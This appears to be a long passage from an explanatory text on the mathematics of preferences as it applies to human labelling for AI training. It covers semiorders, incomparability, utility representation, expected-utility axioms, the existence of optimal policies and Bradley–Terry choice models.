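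More comparisons can help to separate the three states. If two options are equally good, every third option should compare in the same way with both. Scott and Suppes (1958), in *Foundational Aspects of Theories of Measurement*, describe such options as perfect substitutes. Under Kreps's axioms, all indifferent options are perfect substitutes, so no pattern of comparisons could distinguish the three states. If a labeller is indifferent between x and y, and prefers x to some third option z but does not prefer y to z, she does not treat x and y as equals, and she violates negative transitivity.

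### Luce's coffee

The best-known violation of this kind comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which Suzuki (2010) quotes in *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic*. Luce imagines someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five, and 401 cups of coffee numbered 0 to 400. Cup 0 contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each cup after it contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 400 contains five cubes' worth. The drinker cannot taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube, so she is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but she prefers cup 0 to cup 400.

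If her indifference were transitive, the chain of neighbouring cups would make her indifferent between cup 0 and cup 400, but she prefers cup 0. Negative transitivity leads to the same conflict. Since she prefers cup 0 to cup 400, the axiom requires cup 1 to be worse than cup 0 or better than cup 400. She does not find it worse than cup 0, so it must be better than cup 400. The same reasoning applies to each cup in turn up to cup 399, which must also be better than cup 400, even though she cannot taste the difference between those two.

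Suzuki connects the example with the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, although removing nearly all of them does. Suzuki names the economist Armstrong, who wrote in 1939, before Luce's paper, as one of the first to argue that indifference may not be transitive. Border gives a version of the example with single micrograms of sugar. He thinks indifference would ideally be transitive, but accepts that the limits of the senses may prevent it.

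The coffee example is a thought experiment, but it assumes little about the drinker except that her sense of taste has some limit. Jamison and Lau (1973), in *Semiorders and the Theory of Choice*, point out that the usual assumption about preferences implies a virtually perfect power to discriminate between options. A defender of the axiom could reply that the drinker really prefers cup 0 to cup 1, and would say so if the cups were labelled with their sugar content. This is plausible if she is trying to eat less sugar, but if she cares only about the taste, the labels give her no reason to prefer either cup.

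The reply does suggest a useful test, which is to tell the person what the difference is. A labeller who overlooked a small difference that matters to her should form a preference once she learns of it. If she had already considered every difference and judged the answers equal, or was torn between accuracy and tact, the information should change nothing.

Unnoticed differences can also add up. Someone could replace the drinker's cup 0 with cup 1, then cup 1 with cup 2, and so on, without her ever objecting, and then charge her a fee to have cup 0 back. This money pump exploits people who accept swaps between options when they have no preference. A developer faces a similar risk when labellers compare each version of a system only with the previous one. The answers could get worse over many versions, each time by too little for anyone to notice. Comparing the newest version with a much older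 one would reveal the decline.

### Semiorders

Luce's theory keeps the idea of utility but gives up perfect discrimination. In its simplest form, the person prefers one option to another only when the gap in utility exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 1:

x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + 1

A strict preference of this kind is a semiorder. The threshold is a just noticeable difference, a term from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. The idea is statistical there, because the same person may detect a small difference on one trial and miss it on the next. Luce wanted a version without the statistics, so in a semiorder with a threshold of 1, a gap of 0.99 never produces a preference and a gap of 1.01 always does. This fixed threshold is also an idealisation, because nobody's sense of taste is that precise.

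Suppose a labeller compares answers A, B and C, with utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1.4.

- The gap between A and B is 0.7, which is below the threshold, so A ~ B.
- The gap between B and C is also 0.7, so B ~ C.
- The gap between A and C is 1.4, so C ≻ A.

Indifference is not transitive here, because A ~ B and B ~ C but C ≻ A. Negative transitivity also fails, because given C ≻ A it requires C ≻ B or B ≻ A, and neither is true. Strict preference is still transitive in any semiorder. If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, both gaps exceed 1, so the gap between x and z exceeds 2 and x ≻ z. A labeller with a threshold therefore never has cyclic preferences.

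Zheng (2020), in *Preference and Utility*, a chapter of lecture notes, uses the same structure to show that weak preference can be complete without being transitive. A consumer likes sugar but notices only differences of more than one gram, and three cookies contain 1, 1.6 and 2.1 grams. She finds the 1-gram cookie at least as good as the 1.6-gram cookie, and the 1.6-gram cookie at least as good as the 2.1-gram cookie. But she prefers the 2.1-gram cookie to the 1-gram cookie, which violates transitivity. Her weak preference is still complete because, for any two cookies, she finds at least one as good as the other.

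These examples begin with utilities, which an observer cannot see. Scott and Suppes simplify Luce's axioms to three conditions on strict preference alone, which must hold for all options w, x, y and z:

1. Not x ≻ x.
2. If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
3. If w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

A threshold of 1 satisfies all three axioms. No utility exceeds itself by more than 1, so axiom 1 holds. In axiom 2, u(w) − u(x) and u(y) − u(z) both exceed 1, so their sum exceeds 2. This sum equals u(w) − u(z) plus u(y) − u(x), so at least one of these differences must exceed 1. In axiom 3, u(w) exceeds u(y) by more than 2, so for any option z, u(z) must be more than 1 below u(w) or more than 1 above u(y).

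The Scott–Suppes theorem adds the converse. For a finite set of options and any positive number δ, a strict preference satisfies the three axioms if and only if there is a function u such that x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ. The size of δ only sets the units of utility, because multiplying δ and every utility by the same positive number leaves all the preferences unchanged.

To construct the function, one first has to order options that the person cannot tell apart, by comparing them with other options. The labeller is indifferent between A and B, but she prefers C to A and does not prefer C to B, so B must have a higher utility than A. Scott and Suppes rank x at least as high as y if every option better than x is also better than y, and every option worse than y is also worse than x. They show that this gives a complete ranking, possibly with ties. They then work up the ranking from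 the bottom, giving each option a number more than 1 above every option it beats and at most 1 above the other options ranked below it. The axioms guarantee that such a number exists. The numbers are not unique, since 0, 0.5 and 1.3 describe the labeller's preferences over A, B and C just as well as 0, 0.7 and 1.4.

Any preference over finitely many options that satisfies Kreps's axioms is also a semiorder, because one can always choose utilities that place the indifference classes more than 1 apart. With infinitely many options, a fixed threshold can be impossible even for a simple ranking. Suppose each option in an endless series is better than the last, and a further option y is better than all of them. Utility would have to rise by more than 1 at every step, so no finite utility would be high enough for y. *Scott–Suppes representability of semiorders* (2009) gives extra conditions that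 guarantee a fixed threshold. Luce's theory is more flexible, because the just noticeable difference can vary with the level of utility. These complications matter little for labelling, because the number of options is always finite.

### The small-improvement argument

In a semiorder, a person has no preference between two options when the difference between them is too small. But people can also lack a preference for reasons unrelated to the size of the difference. In an example by the philosopher Joseph Raz, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, a person can have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The two lives are obviously very different, but neither seems better. The small-improvement argument has four premises and is meant to show that the two are not equally good either.

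1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. A slightly improved legal career, perhaps with a little more pay, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical career.
4. If two options are equally good, anything better than one of them is better than the other.

If the two careers were equally good, then by premises 2 and 4 the improved legal career would be better than the musical one, which contradicts premise 3. So the two careers are not equally good, and by premise 1 neither is better. According to Rabinowicz, the philosopher Ruth Chang uses the same argument to rule out two artists being equally good. She imagines a third artist who is very similar to one of them but slightly better.

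Premise 4 is hard to reject, and it is a theorem under Kreps's axioms if "equally good" means indifferent. The argument shows that the person's indifference between the two careers is not a judgement that they are equally good. It cannot show that she isn't indifferent, because on Kreps's definitions she is indifferent if she prefers neither. The argument also gives another counterexample to negative transitivity, because she prefers the improved legal career to the original but does not prefer the improved one to the musical career, or the musical career to the original.

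The usual reply is to question premises 1 and 3. A person who cannot say that the improved legal career is better has not thereby judged that it is not better; she may be uncertain. If she could be wrong by a wide margin about how well each career would suit her, a small rise in pay should not settle the question, even if one career is in fact better or the two are exactly equal. Alternatively, "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that there is no definite answer. The thesis *How It All Relates: Exploring the Space of Value Relations* combines these two explanations. It defends the view that in every hard case one option is better, the other is better or they are equally good, although sometimes we do not know which and sometimes it is indeterminate which. It also rejects "parity", a proposed fourth relation that would hold between options when none of the usual three does.

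These replies are good if the question is whether the careers themselves are incomparable. Uncertainty and incomparability would both produce the same hesitation, so the hesitation alone does not show which one is present. The replies are a weaker defence of negative transitivity, because Kreps's relation describes a person's judgements. If she does not judge the improved legal career better than the musical one, she has no strict preference for it in Kreps's sense, even if she would form a preference after a year of experience in both.

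The argument also cannot distinguish incomparability from an unnoticed difference. If the original legal career has a utility of 0, the musical career 0.7 and the improved legal career 1.4, and differences below 1 go unnoticed, then all the judgements in premises 1 to 3 follow. The labeller made the same judgements about A, B and C.

A second improvement can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the person prefers a twice-improved legal career to the once-improved one, and the once-improved one to the original. Axiom 3 for semiorders then requires the twice-improved career to be better than the musical one, or the musical career to be better than the original legal one. She has already denied the second, so if a single utility with a fixed threshold explains her hesitation, two noticeable improvements must end it. If she still has no preference after two, or five, she is not hesitating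 because the difference is too small to notice. The person with two goods is in this position, because her rule does not rank (15, 6) against (10, 10), (9, 9) or (8, 8), although it ranks those three against one another.

| Why x ~ y | After one noticeable improvement to x | After two |
|---|---|---|
| x and y are equally good | she prefers x | she prefers x |
| the difference is below a fixed threshold | she may or may not prefer x | she prefers x |
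| she cannot compare them | she may or may not prefer x | she may or may not prefer x |

An improvement counts as noticeable here if she prefers the improved version of x to the previous one. The test can rule out equality or a threshold but cannot prove either, because a person who cannot compare two options may be able to rank them after a single improvement.

### Conflict between several utilities

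A natural way to model incomparability is to give the person more than one utility function. Rabinowicz notes that even if a single number cannot represent how two items compare, a vector (a list of numbers for each item) might. Suppose the person in Raz's example cares about income and creative fulfilment, and scores each career on both. Suppose also that the improved legal career offers more interesting cases as well as higher pay, so that it scores higher than the original legal career on both.

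| Career | Income | Fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 7 | 2 |
| Improved lawyer | 8 | 3 |
| Clarinettist | 3 | 9 |

If she prefers one career to another only when it scores higher on both, she prefers the improved legal career to the original and has no preference between music and either legal career. Economists call this Pareto dominance. Her preferences, like those of the woman with two goods, are transitive but not negatively transitive. No threshold is involved, since she can see every difference.

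The model affects what she chooses from larger sets. Offered only the original legal career and music, she finds both acceptable. If the improved legal career is also available, she rejects the original and keeps the other two. This violates Sen's property beta, which requires her to either accept both the original legal career and music from the larger set or reject both. Property alpha still holds, because if she prefers nothing in a large set to a given career, she also prefers nothing to it in a smaller set drawn from the large one.

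Benavoli and Azzimonti report a theorem by Moulin (1985) that uses two other conditions in place of beta. For finitely many options, a person's choices are the undominated options under some finite list of strict preferences if and only if the choices satisfy alpha, expansion and Aizerman's condition. Expansion requires that an option chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from the two sets combined. Aizerman's condition requires that removing options the person did not choose never adds anything to the chosen set. Since each strict preference in the list has its own utility function, a modeller can infer several utilities from choices without asking the person about income or fulfilment.

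Benavoli and Azzimonti describe another way that someone with several utilities may choose, which is to take only options that are best on at least one of them. Suppose a career as a music teacher, scoring 5 on income and 5 on fulfilment, is added to the original legal career and the clarinet. Neither alternative beats teaching on both scores, so Pareto dominance does not rule it out, but this person rejects it because it comes first on neither. She would accept teaching if law were the only alternative, because teaching scores higher on fulfilment, or if the clarinet were, because teaching scores higher on income. Her choices therefore violate expansion. Benavoli and Azzimonti call them "pseudo-rational", which is unfair to someone who has a good reason to avoid compromises.

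Fixed weights would remove the conflict. If income and fulfilment counted equally, law would score 4.5 and the clarinet 6, so she would prefer music. On this model, a person who cannot compare the careers has no settled weights. A developer who fits a single score to her labels will still get a ranking of the careers, but the trade-off she declined to make will come from the fitting procedure.

The word "incommensurable" can be confusing here, because philosophers also use it for cases in which every option can be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites James Griffin's notion of trumping, where any amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. Someone for whom fulfilment trumps income can rank all these careers by comparing fulfilment first.

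### A separate symbol for incomparability

Researchers in machine learning did not always use Kreps's three-way division. In 2013, four years before the larger survey that adopted Kreps's symbols, Wirth and Fürnkranz's *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* gave incomparability its own symbol, ⊥. The paper takes weak preference as the basic relation, so two trajectories x and y can be related in four ways, depending on whether x is at least as good as y and whether y is at least as good as x.

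| Is x at least as good as y? | Is y at least as good as x? | Wirth and Fürnkranz | Kreps |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | x ≻ y | x ≻ y |
| no | yes | y ≻ x | y ≻ x |
| yes | yes | x ~ y | x ~ y |
| no | no | x ⊥ y | x ~ y |

The columns differ because Kreps starts from strict preference, while Wirth and Fürnkranz start from weak preference. In Kreps's sense, a person weakly prefers x to y whenever they do not strictly prefer y to x, so someone who cannot compare two options weakly prefers each to the other. For Wirth and Fürnkranz, x ≽ y is a positive judgement that the person may decline to make. Border's feelings about Cork and Ayr belong in the last row.

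Wirth and Fürnkranz note that researchers often assume there are no incomparable pairs, for example by giving each trajectory a single utility. They say this guarantees a single optimal solution, although under their definitions two trajectories could tie for best. If some pairs are incomparable, there may be no best trajectory, and the system can only look for the Pareto front, the trajectories that no other trajectory beats. Wirth and Fürnkranz also allow utility to be a vector, but note that the number of its components is usually unknown.

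The extra symbol does not help with unnoticed differences. Luce's coffee drinker would say that cup 0 is at least as good as cup 1 and cup 1 at least as good as cup 0, so the pair would be marked ~, just like cups that are equally good. Only comparisons with other cups could tell the two cases apart. But a labelling form could offer "equally good" and "cannot compare" as separate answers, which would record the distinction that Wirth and Fürnkranz make. A developer could then treat "equally good" as evidence that two scores should be close, without drawing the same conclusion from "cannot compare".

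## From a consistent ranking to a utility number

With finitely many options, a strict preference satisfies Kreps's two axioms if and only if it has a utility function, so one score per answer is enough to describe a consistent labeller. But these scores give only a ranking, and a system that maximises expected reward needs more than a ranking.

### Counting the options that each option beats

Any preference with a utility function u satisfies the axioms. If u(x) > u(y), then u(y) > u(x) is false, which gives asymmetry. For any third option z, either u(z) is below u(x), so x ≻ z, or u(z) is at least u(x) and therefore above u(y), so z ≻ y. This gives negative transitivity.

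For the converse, take a preference that satisfies both axioms, and let n(x) be the number of options to which the person strictly prefers x.

- If x ≻ y, then x beats everything that y beats, because strict preference is transitive. It also beats y, and y does not beat itself. So n(x) is at least n(y) + 1.
- If x ~ y, then x and y beat exactly the same options, because indifferent options are interchangeable. So n(x) = n(y).

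Since exactly one of x ≻ y, y ≻ x and x ~ y is true, n(x) > n(y) exactly when x ≻ y. The count n is therefore a utility function.

Suppose a labeller thinks answer A is best, B and C are equally good, and D is worst. Counting the answers that are worse than each one gives 3, 1, 1 and 0. *Theory of Choice*, a chapter of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, instead counts the answers that are no better than each one, including itself, which gives 4, 3, 3 and 1. Both sets represent the same preference. The gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and D in the first set but half of it in the second, so the sizes of the gaps mean nothing.

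Without negative transitivity, counting gives the wrong answer. Fishburn (1970) used the same two axioms in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, eighteen years before Kreps's book. He describes someone who thinks $1,000 is about the best amount for a grant. This person prefers $955 to $950 but has no sure preference between $1,080 and either of them. The counts for $955, $950 and $1,080 are 1, 0 and 0, which wrongly puts $955 above $1,080. No other numbers would work either, for the same reason as in the example of the woman comparing bundles of two goods.

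Fishburn proves a weaker theorem for such people. If strict preference is irreflexive and transitive, and the set of options is finite, each option can be given a number so that x's number is higher than y's whenever x ≻ y. But x's number can also be higher when the person has no preference between x and y. A developer who fits a score to such a person's labels can therefore reproduce all of the person's preferences, but will also attribute some preferences that the person does not have.

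### Infinite sets and lexicographic preferences

Counting also fails when an option can beat infinitely many others. If the options are the integers and larger is better, every option beats infinitely many others.

Fishburn's proof for this case assigns the numbers one at a time. The first option on a list gets 0. Each later option gets the same number as any earlier option it ties with. If it ties with none, it gets a number above all the earlier ones if it is better than all of them, below them if it is worse than all of them, and otherwise between those of its nearest neighbours. Such a number always exists, because there is another fraction between any two fractions. The method works for any countable set, meaning one whose members can be listed as first, second, third and so on. All finite texts in a fixed alphabet can be listed this way, shortest first, so the theorem covers every answer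 a chatbot could write.

When a set is too large to list, such as the real numbers between 0 and 1, the two axioms do not guarantee a utility function. The usual counterexample is a lexicographic preference, which ranks options by one feature and uses a second only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words. Suppose an answer's accuracy can be any real number between 0 and 1, and each answer is either polite or rude. A labeller always prefers the more accurate answer, and prefers the polite one when accuracy is equal. Her preferences satisfy both axioms, but no utility function represents them, by an argument in Mark Dean's lecture notes.

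1. At each level of accuracy, the polite answer needs a higher number than the rude one, so there is an interval between the two numbers.
2. Intervals for different levels cannot overlap, because a polite answer must have a lower number than any more accurate answer, even a rude one.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, so there must be a different fraction for each real number between 0 and 1.
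4. This is impossible, because the fractions can form a list and the real numbers cannot.

The missing condition requires a countable set Z of options such that, whenever x ≻ y, some z in Z satisfies x ≽ z ≽ y. According to Dean, a complete and transitive weak preference has a utility function if and only if such a set exists. Fishburn uses a closely related condition and admits that it has no simple, intuitive interpretation.

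Economists often assume continuity instead. A preference is continuous if, whenever x ≻ y, every option close enough to x is better than every option close enough to y. The lexicographic labeller violates this. She prefers a polite answer with accuracy 0.8 to a rude one with accuracy 0.8, but she prefers the rude one if its accuracy rises by any amount. On suitable sets, continuity guarantees a utility function, although MIT OpenCourseWare points out that some discontinuous preferences have one too.

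If accuracy comes in whole percentage points, a utility function can represent lexicographic preferences. One such function is twice the accuracy score, plus 1 if the answer is polite. Infinite sets are still important because a person may have to compare gambles. As Dean points out, even two prizes make uncountably many gambles, because the probability of winning the better prize can be any number from 0 to 1.

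### Fitting a utility function to an incomplete list

A developer sees only a list of comparisons, which rarely covers every pair of options. A finite list of strict comparisons fits some utility function if and only if it contains no cycle. A cycle from x₁ back to x₁ would require u(x₁) > u(x₁), which is impossible. If there is no cycle, some ranking agrees with every comparison, and numbering the options from the bottom of that ranking gives a utility function. Fishburn sets a more general version as an exercise, and Dean's notes extend the result to lists that also contain "at least as good as" comparisons.

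A utility function fitted in this way is less informative than one for a complete preference. If x has a higher number than y, the person may have said that x is better, a chain of other comparisons may imply it, or the list may contain no evidence about the pair. Two functions that fit the list can rank the same pair in opposite orders.

Alice's 19 comparisons of home temperatures, from the tutorial by Benavoli and Azzimonti, contain no cycle, so some utility function fits them. But 17 and 18 degrees do not appear in any comparison, and Alice never ranks another temperature above 12, 16, 19 or 20 degrees. A utility function that is highest at 12 degrees fits her answers as well as one that is highest at 20. Benavoli and Azzimonti can still predict comparisons missing from her data, because their method assumes that utility varies smoothly, so nearby temperatures should have similar utilities.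 This assumption about Alice is reasonable for temperatures, but it does not come from her answers.

### Ordinal utility and expected reward

If u is a utility function for a complete preference, applying any strictly increasing function to its values gives another utility function for the same preference. A developer could double or cube all the scores without changing which of two options scores higher. Economists call such a utility ordinal because only the order of its values matters.

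According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, ordinalists such as Vilfredo Pareto argued at the start of the twentieth century that people's choices are the only secure basis for judging utility. When somebody chooses tea over coffee, we learn which has the higher utility but not by how much.

This is enough for a system that can predict the result of every action with certainty, since it can pick the action whose result has the highest number. A system that can't usually maximises expected reward, which means multiplying the reward of each possible result by its probability and adding the products, so the sizes of the gaps between rewards affect what it does.

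Suppose that a labeller ranks three trajectories of a robot crossing a room. A quick crossing (a) is better than a slow one (b), which is better than a collision (c). Two utility functions fit this ranking:

| Utility function | Quick crossing (a) | Slow crossing (b) | Collision (c) | Even chance of a or c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The robot can take a cautious route that leads to b for certain, or a fast route with an even chance of a or c. With the first function it takes the cautious route, because b's utility of 0.9 is higher than the fast route's expected utility of 0.5. With the second it takes the fast route and collides half the time. The robot takes the fast route only if the probability of a quick crossing is above 90% with the first function, or above 10% with the second. More labels on these three trajectories would not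 help choose between the functions, because a consistent labeller would repeat the same ranking.

The gaps between scores can matter even when the outcomes are certain. If a chatbot's training penalizes moving away from a reference version, a larger gap between two scores can outweigh a larger penalty, so widening the gaps may change the chatbot's answers.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

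The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s how preferences between gambles can determine the gaps between utility numbers. A gamble assigns a probability to each outcome. If p and r are gambles, αp + (1 − α)r is the gamble that gives p with probability α and r otherwise. Kreps gives three axioms, which must hold for all gambles p, q and r.

1. Strict preference between gambles is asymmetric and negatively transitive.
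2. Independence: if p ≻ q, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ αq + (1 − α)r for every α above 0 and up to 1.
3. The Archimedean axiom: if p ≻ q ≻ r, there are probabilities α and β, strictly between 0 and 1, such that αp + (1 − α)r ≻ q ≻ βp + (1 − β)r.

The usual argument for independence is that if r occurs, the person gets the same thing from either mixture, and if it does not, they get p or q, and they prefer p. The Archimedean axiom rules out outcomes so bad or so good that even the smallest chance of them outweighs everything else.

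These axioms hold if and only if there is a utility function u on outcomes such that p ≻ q exactly when p has the higher expected utility. To find the numbers, let a be the best outcome and c the worst, and set u(a) = 1 and u(c) = 0. For any other outcome b, the axioms imply that there is exactly one probability at which the person is indifferent between getting b for certain and a gamble that gives a with that probability and c otherwise. This probability is u(b). If the labeller is indifferent when the chance of a quick crossing is 90%, the robot's first utility function is correct and the second is wrong.

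Now take a gamble with a 30% chance of a, a 40% chance of b and a 30% chance of c. Independence lets us replace b with the equally good gamble, so the total chance of a becomes 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. This is also the expected utility of the original gamble. Every gamble reduces in this way to a chance of the best outcome, and the person prefers the gamble with the larger chance.

Fixing u(a) and u(c) determines u(b). Choosing other values for u(a) and u(c) only changes the scale and the origin, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Any other utility function whose expected utilities match the ranking has the form ku + m, where k is positive. Such a utility is cardinal, meaning that ratios between gaps are meaningful. In the example, the gap between b and c is nine times the gap between a and b, whatever the units.

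Independence is needed for this result, because a person can rank all gambles consistently without ranking them by expected utility. Suppose someone judges every gamble by its worst possible outcome. The utility of that outcome is an ordinal utility function for their preferences. If they prefer a to b and b to c, they are still indifferent between an even chance of a or c and an even chance of b or c, because the worst outcome of both is c. Independence requires them to prefer the first gamble, and any expected utility ranking that puts a above b also puts the first gamble above the second.

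A cardinal utility does not necessarily measure how strongly a person feels. A labeller with u(b) = 0.9 may like slow crossings almost as much as quick ones, or may dislike taking risks. Fishburn treats strength of preference and expected utility separately, with one chapter on comparing differences in preference and others on expected utility.

Labellers usually compare trajectories or answers, not gambles over them, so their rankings do not determine the scale of the utility numbers. The Bradley–Terry model gets its scale from how often labellers choose one option over another, rather than from choices between gambles.

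### The Allais objection

The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate independence. Both choices use a lottery in which one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn at random. The first choice is between gambles 1A and 1B, and the second is between 2A and 2B.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
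| 1B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| 2B | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer 1A, a certain million, to 1B, but prefer 2B to 2A. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 give the same prize whichever gamble the person takes, so by independence only the first eleven tickets should matter. On those tickets, 1A is identical to 2A and 1B to 2B. Anyone who prefers 1A to 1B should therefore prefer 2A to 2B. Kahneman and Tversky (1979) gave 94 respondents a choice problem of their own, and a majority violated independence.

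If the axioms are a standard for how to choose, the table is a good argument that the common answers are a mistake, because it is much easier to see in a table that the last 89 tickets make no difference. But someone who chooses 1B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after giving up a certain million, and may reasonably feel worse than someone who gets nothing after choosing 2B. If that disappointment is part of the outcome, "nothing" is not the same outcome in the two choices, and the common answers are consistent with independence. However, if we accept this defence, we can infer less about preferences in one choice from preferences in the other.

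Independence is harder to defend as a description of how people choose. Economists including Machina and Quiggin have developed theories that weaken it while keeping a complete and transitive ranking of gambles. If labellers have such preferences, a developer cannot represent their judgements about risk by the expected value of any reward assigned to the prizes, even if the labellers are consistent in the sense of Kreps's two axioms.

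### When an optimal policy exists

A policy is a rule that gives a system's next action, or a probability for each possible action, after any history of events. When the environment is partly random, a policy leads to a probability distribution over trajectories, so choosing a policy is choosing a gamble.

In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) use this to study learning from preferences without assuming a reward. They start from a preference relation over distributions over trajectories, with finitely many possible observations, actions and steps. What happens next can depend on the whole history, as it does in a conversation. A policy is optimal if, after every history that could occur, continuing with it is at least as good as continuing with any other policy.

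A complete and transitive preference does not guarantee that an optimal policy exists. In one counterexample, a system chooses twice whether to press a button or wait, and it sees the result of a fair coin toss after each choice. If it is certain that the system waits first and then sees heads, more presses are better. In every other case, fewer presses are better. At the start, no policy can guarantee heads, so the best plan is never to press. But once the system has waited and seen heads, pressing is better, so no policy is optimal throughout.

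The preference in this example violates a condition that Colaço Carr and colleagues call consistency, which is different from Suzumura's condition of the same name. It requires that if B is at least as good as A, then mixing B with any C is at least as good as mixing A with C in the same proportions. When a preference is complete, transitive and consistent in this sense, there is always an optimal policy that never chooses at random.

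The proof works backwards from the last step. After each history with one step left, the system chooses an action at least as good as every other, which exists because there are finitely many actions. It then does the same one step earlier, given what it will do afterwards, and so on back to the start. By consistency, improving what happens after one history cannot make the overall gamble worse.

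A reward requires more. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, there is a reward whose expected total represents the preference exactly when two further conditions also hold:

- Convexity extends consistency in both directions, so that mixing A and B with the same C never creates or removes a strict preference.
- Interpolation requires that, if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

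Some goals therefore have an optimal policy but no reward that represents them. In one example, any plan with some risk of an unacceptable event is worse than every plan with no risk, and among risky plans only the size of the risk matters. A person with this goal prefers a quick success to a slow one, but is indifferent between them once each comes with the same 1% risk of the unacceptable event, which violates convexity. Wirth and colleagues' cancer treatment problem is similar, because any finite penalty for death implies that a large enough benefit would justify a small enough risk of it.

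Rewards can still work in any one environment of this kind. There are finitely many policies that do not choose at random, so a large enough finite penalty will lead the system to an optimal policy. But it is hard to know how large the penalty must be, because one that works in one environment may be too small in another where the safer policy reduces the risk by less.

Another example is a lexicographic preference that ranks gambles over trajectories by one score and uses a second score only to break ties. With finitely many trajectories, a utility function can represent the ranking of the trajectories themselves. But there are uncountably many gambles over them, and by the argument about non-overlapping intervals, no utility function can represent the preferences between gambles. An optimal policy still exists, because these preferences satisfy consistency.

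### Rewards that add up over steps

The total reward in this theorem is a sum over steps, but the sum adds no restriction because the reward at each step can depend on the entire history. A developer could set the reward to zero at every step except the last, and set the last reward to the utility of the whole trajectory.

In much of reinforcement learning, the reward at a step depends only on the current state and action, so it cannot represent some preferences. Suppose a user makes the same complaint twice in one conversation. A labeller thinks the chatbot should apologise once, because apologising twice is irritating and not apologising is rude. If the reward depends only on the user's latest message and the chatbot's reply, and every step has equal weight, the second apology earns as much as the first. One apology for certain then has the same expected reward as a coin toss between two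 apologies and none. The labeller prefers the single apology to either result of the toss, so no reward of this form represents her preferences.

Colaço Carr and colleagues describe a condition that excludes such cases. Under this condition, preferences between gambles depend only on how often each pair of a feature and an action occurs on average, perhaps with less weight given to later steps. The features are whatever the system keeps from the history, such as the latest few messages. The labeller violates the condition because the coin toss and the single apology have the same frequencies.

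When preferences depend only on the frequencies, one can treat the frequencies as probabilities and apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to them. If the axioms hold, each feature-action pair has its own reward, and the weighted sum of these rewards over the steps represents the preferences.

The system must also be able to act well using only the features. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that some optimal policy depends only on the features if preferences over the frequencies are complete, transitive and consistent, and the features are informative enough. If two histories have the same features, any given action must lead to the same probabilities for the next observation, and the same action and observation must lead to the same new features.

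The apology problem therefore depends on what the features include. If they also record whether the chatbot has already apologised, the first and second apologies belong to different pairs, and the second can have a lower reward.

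## Choice probabilities and noisy labels

A labeller who compares thousands of answers will eventually contradict herself, and a utility function alone cannot account for this. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels, one of which ranks A over B while a later one ranks B over A. If labels always follow utility, these two cannot both occur, so the whole data set has zero probability under every utility function. The developer then cannot use the other 9,998 labels to choose between utility functions.

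Most methods solve this by replacing the relation x ≻ y with a choice probability p(x, y), the probability that the labeller picks x when she compares x and y. If she has to pick one of them, p(x, y) + p(y, x) = 1. Each label is then a random draw, and two contradictory labels about A and B are merely evidence that p(A, B) is not very close to 0 or 1.

### Utility plus random error

The standard models keep the utility function and suppose that the labeller misjudges each option by a random amount. Benavoli and Azzimonti call them random utility models. She picks x over y when

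u(x) + ε(x) > u(y) + ε(y)

where the errors ε(x) and ε(y) are independent draws from the same distribution. The choice probability depends on which distribution that is.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone used the normal, or Gaussian, distribution in 1927. The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal. If we measure utility in units of that difference's standard deviation, the model becomes

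p(x, y) = Φ(u(x) − u(y))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Errors with a Gumbel distribution lead to the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who described it in a 1952 paper. A Gumbel error is below t with probability exp(−exp(−t)).

1. Let T(x) = exp(−u(x) − ε(x)). The better an option seems to the labeller, the smaller T is, so she picks the option with the smaller T.
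2. The Gumbel formula implies that T(x) exceeds any positive number s with probability exp(−s·exp(u(x))). This is how long one waits for an event that occurs at a constant rate of exp(u(x)).
3. When two such events compete, the probability that x's event comes first is x's share of the combined rate.

The result is

p(x, y) = exp(u(x)) / (exp(u(x)) + exp(u(y))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(x) − u(y))))

which is the logistic function of the utility difference. The labeller picks the better option 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 95% when it is 3.

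The two models are hard to tell apart when the options are close in utility. Suppose we choose the units so that both models give a 73% chance of picking the better option at a utility gap of 1. At a gap of 5, however, the labeller picks the worse option about seven times in 1,000 under Bradley–Terry and about once in 1,000 under Thurstone's model. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, attribute the use of the logistic form to a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

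### Luce's choice axiom and the fitting loss

Luce derived the same formula in 1959 without making assumptions about errors. His choice axiom implies that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing x and y is the same in every set that contains both. If a labeller picks A three times as often as B when they are the only two answers, she also does so when choosing from ten answers that include both. When no probability is 0 or 1, each option can therefore be given a positive weight v(x), and the probability of choosing an option is its weight divided by the total weight of the set. With two options this is the Bradley–Terry model, and u(x) is the logarithm of v(x).

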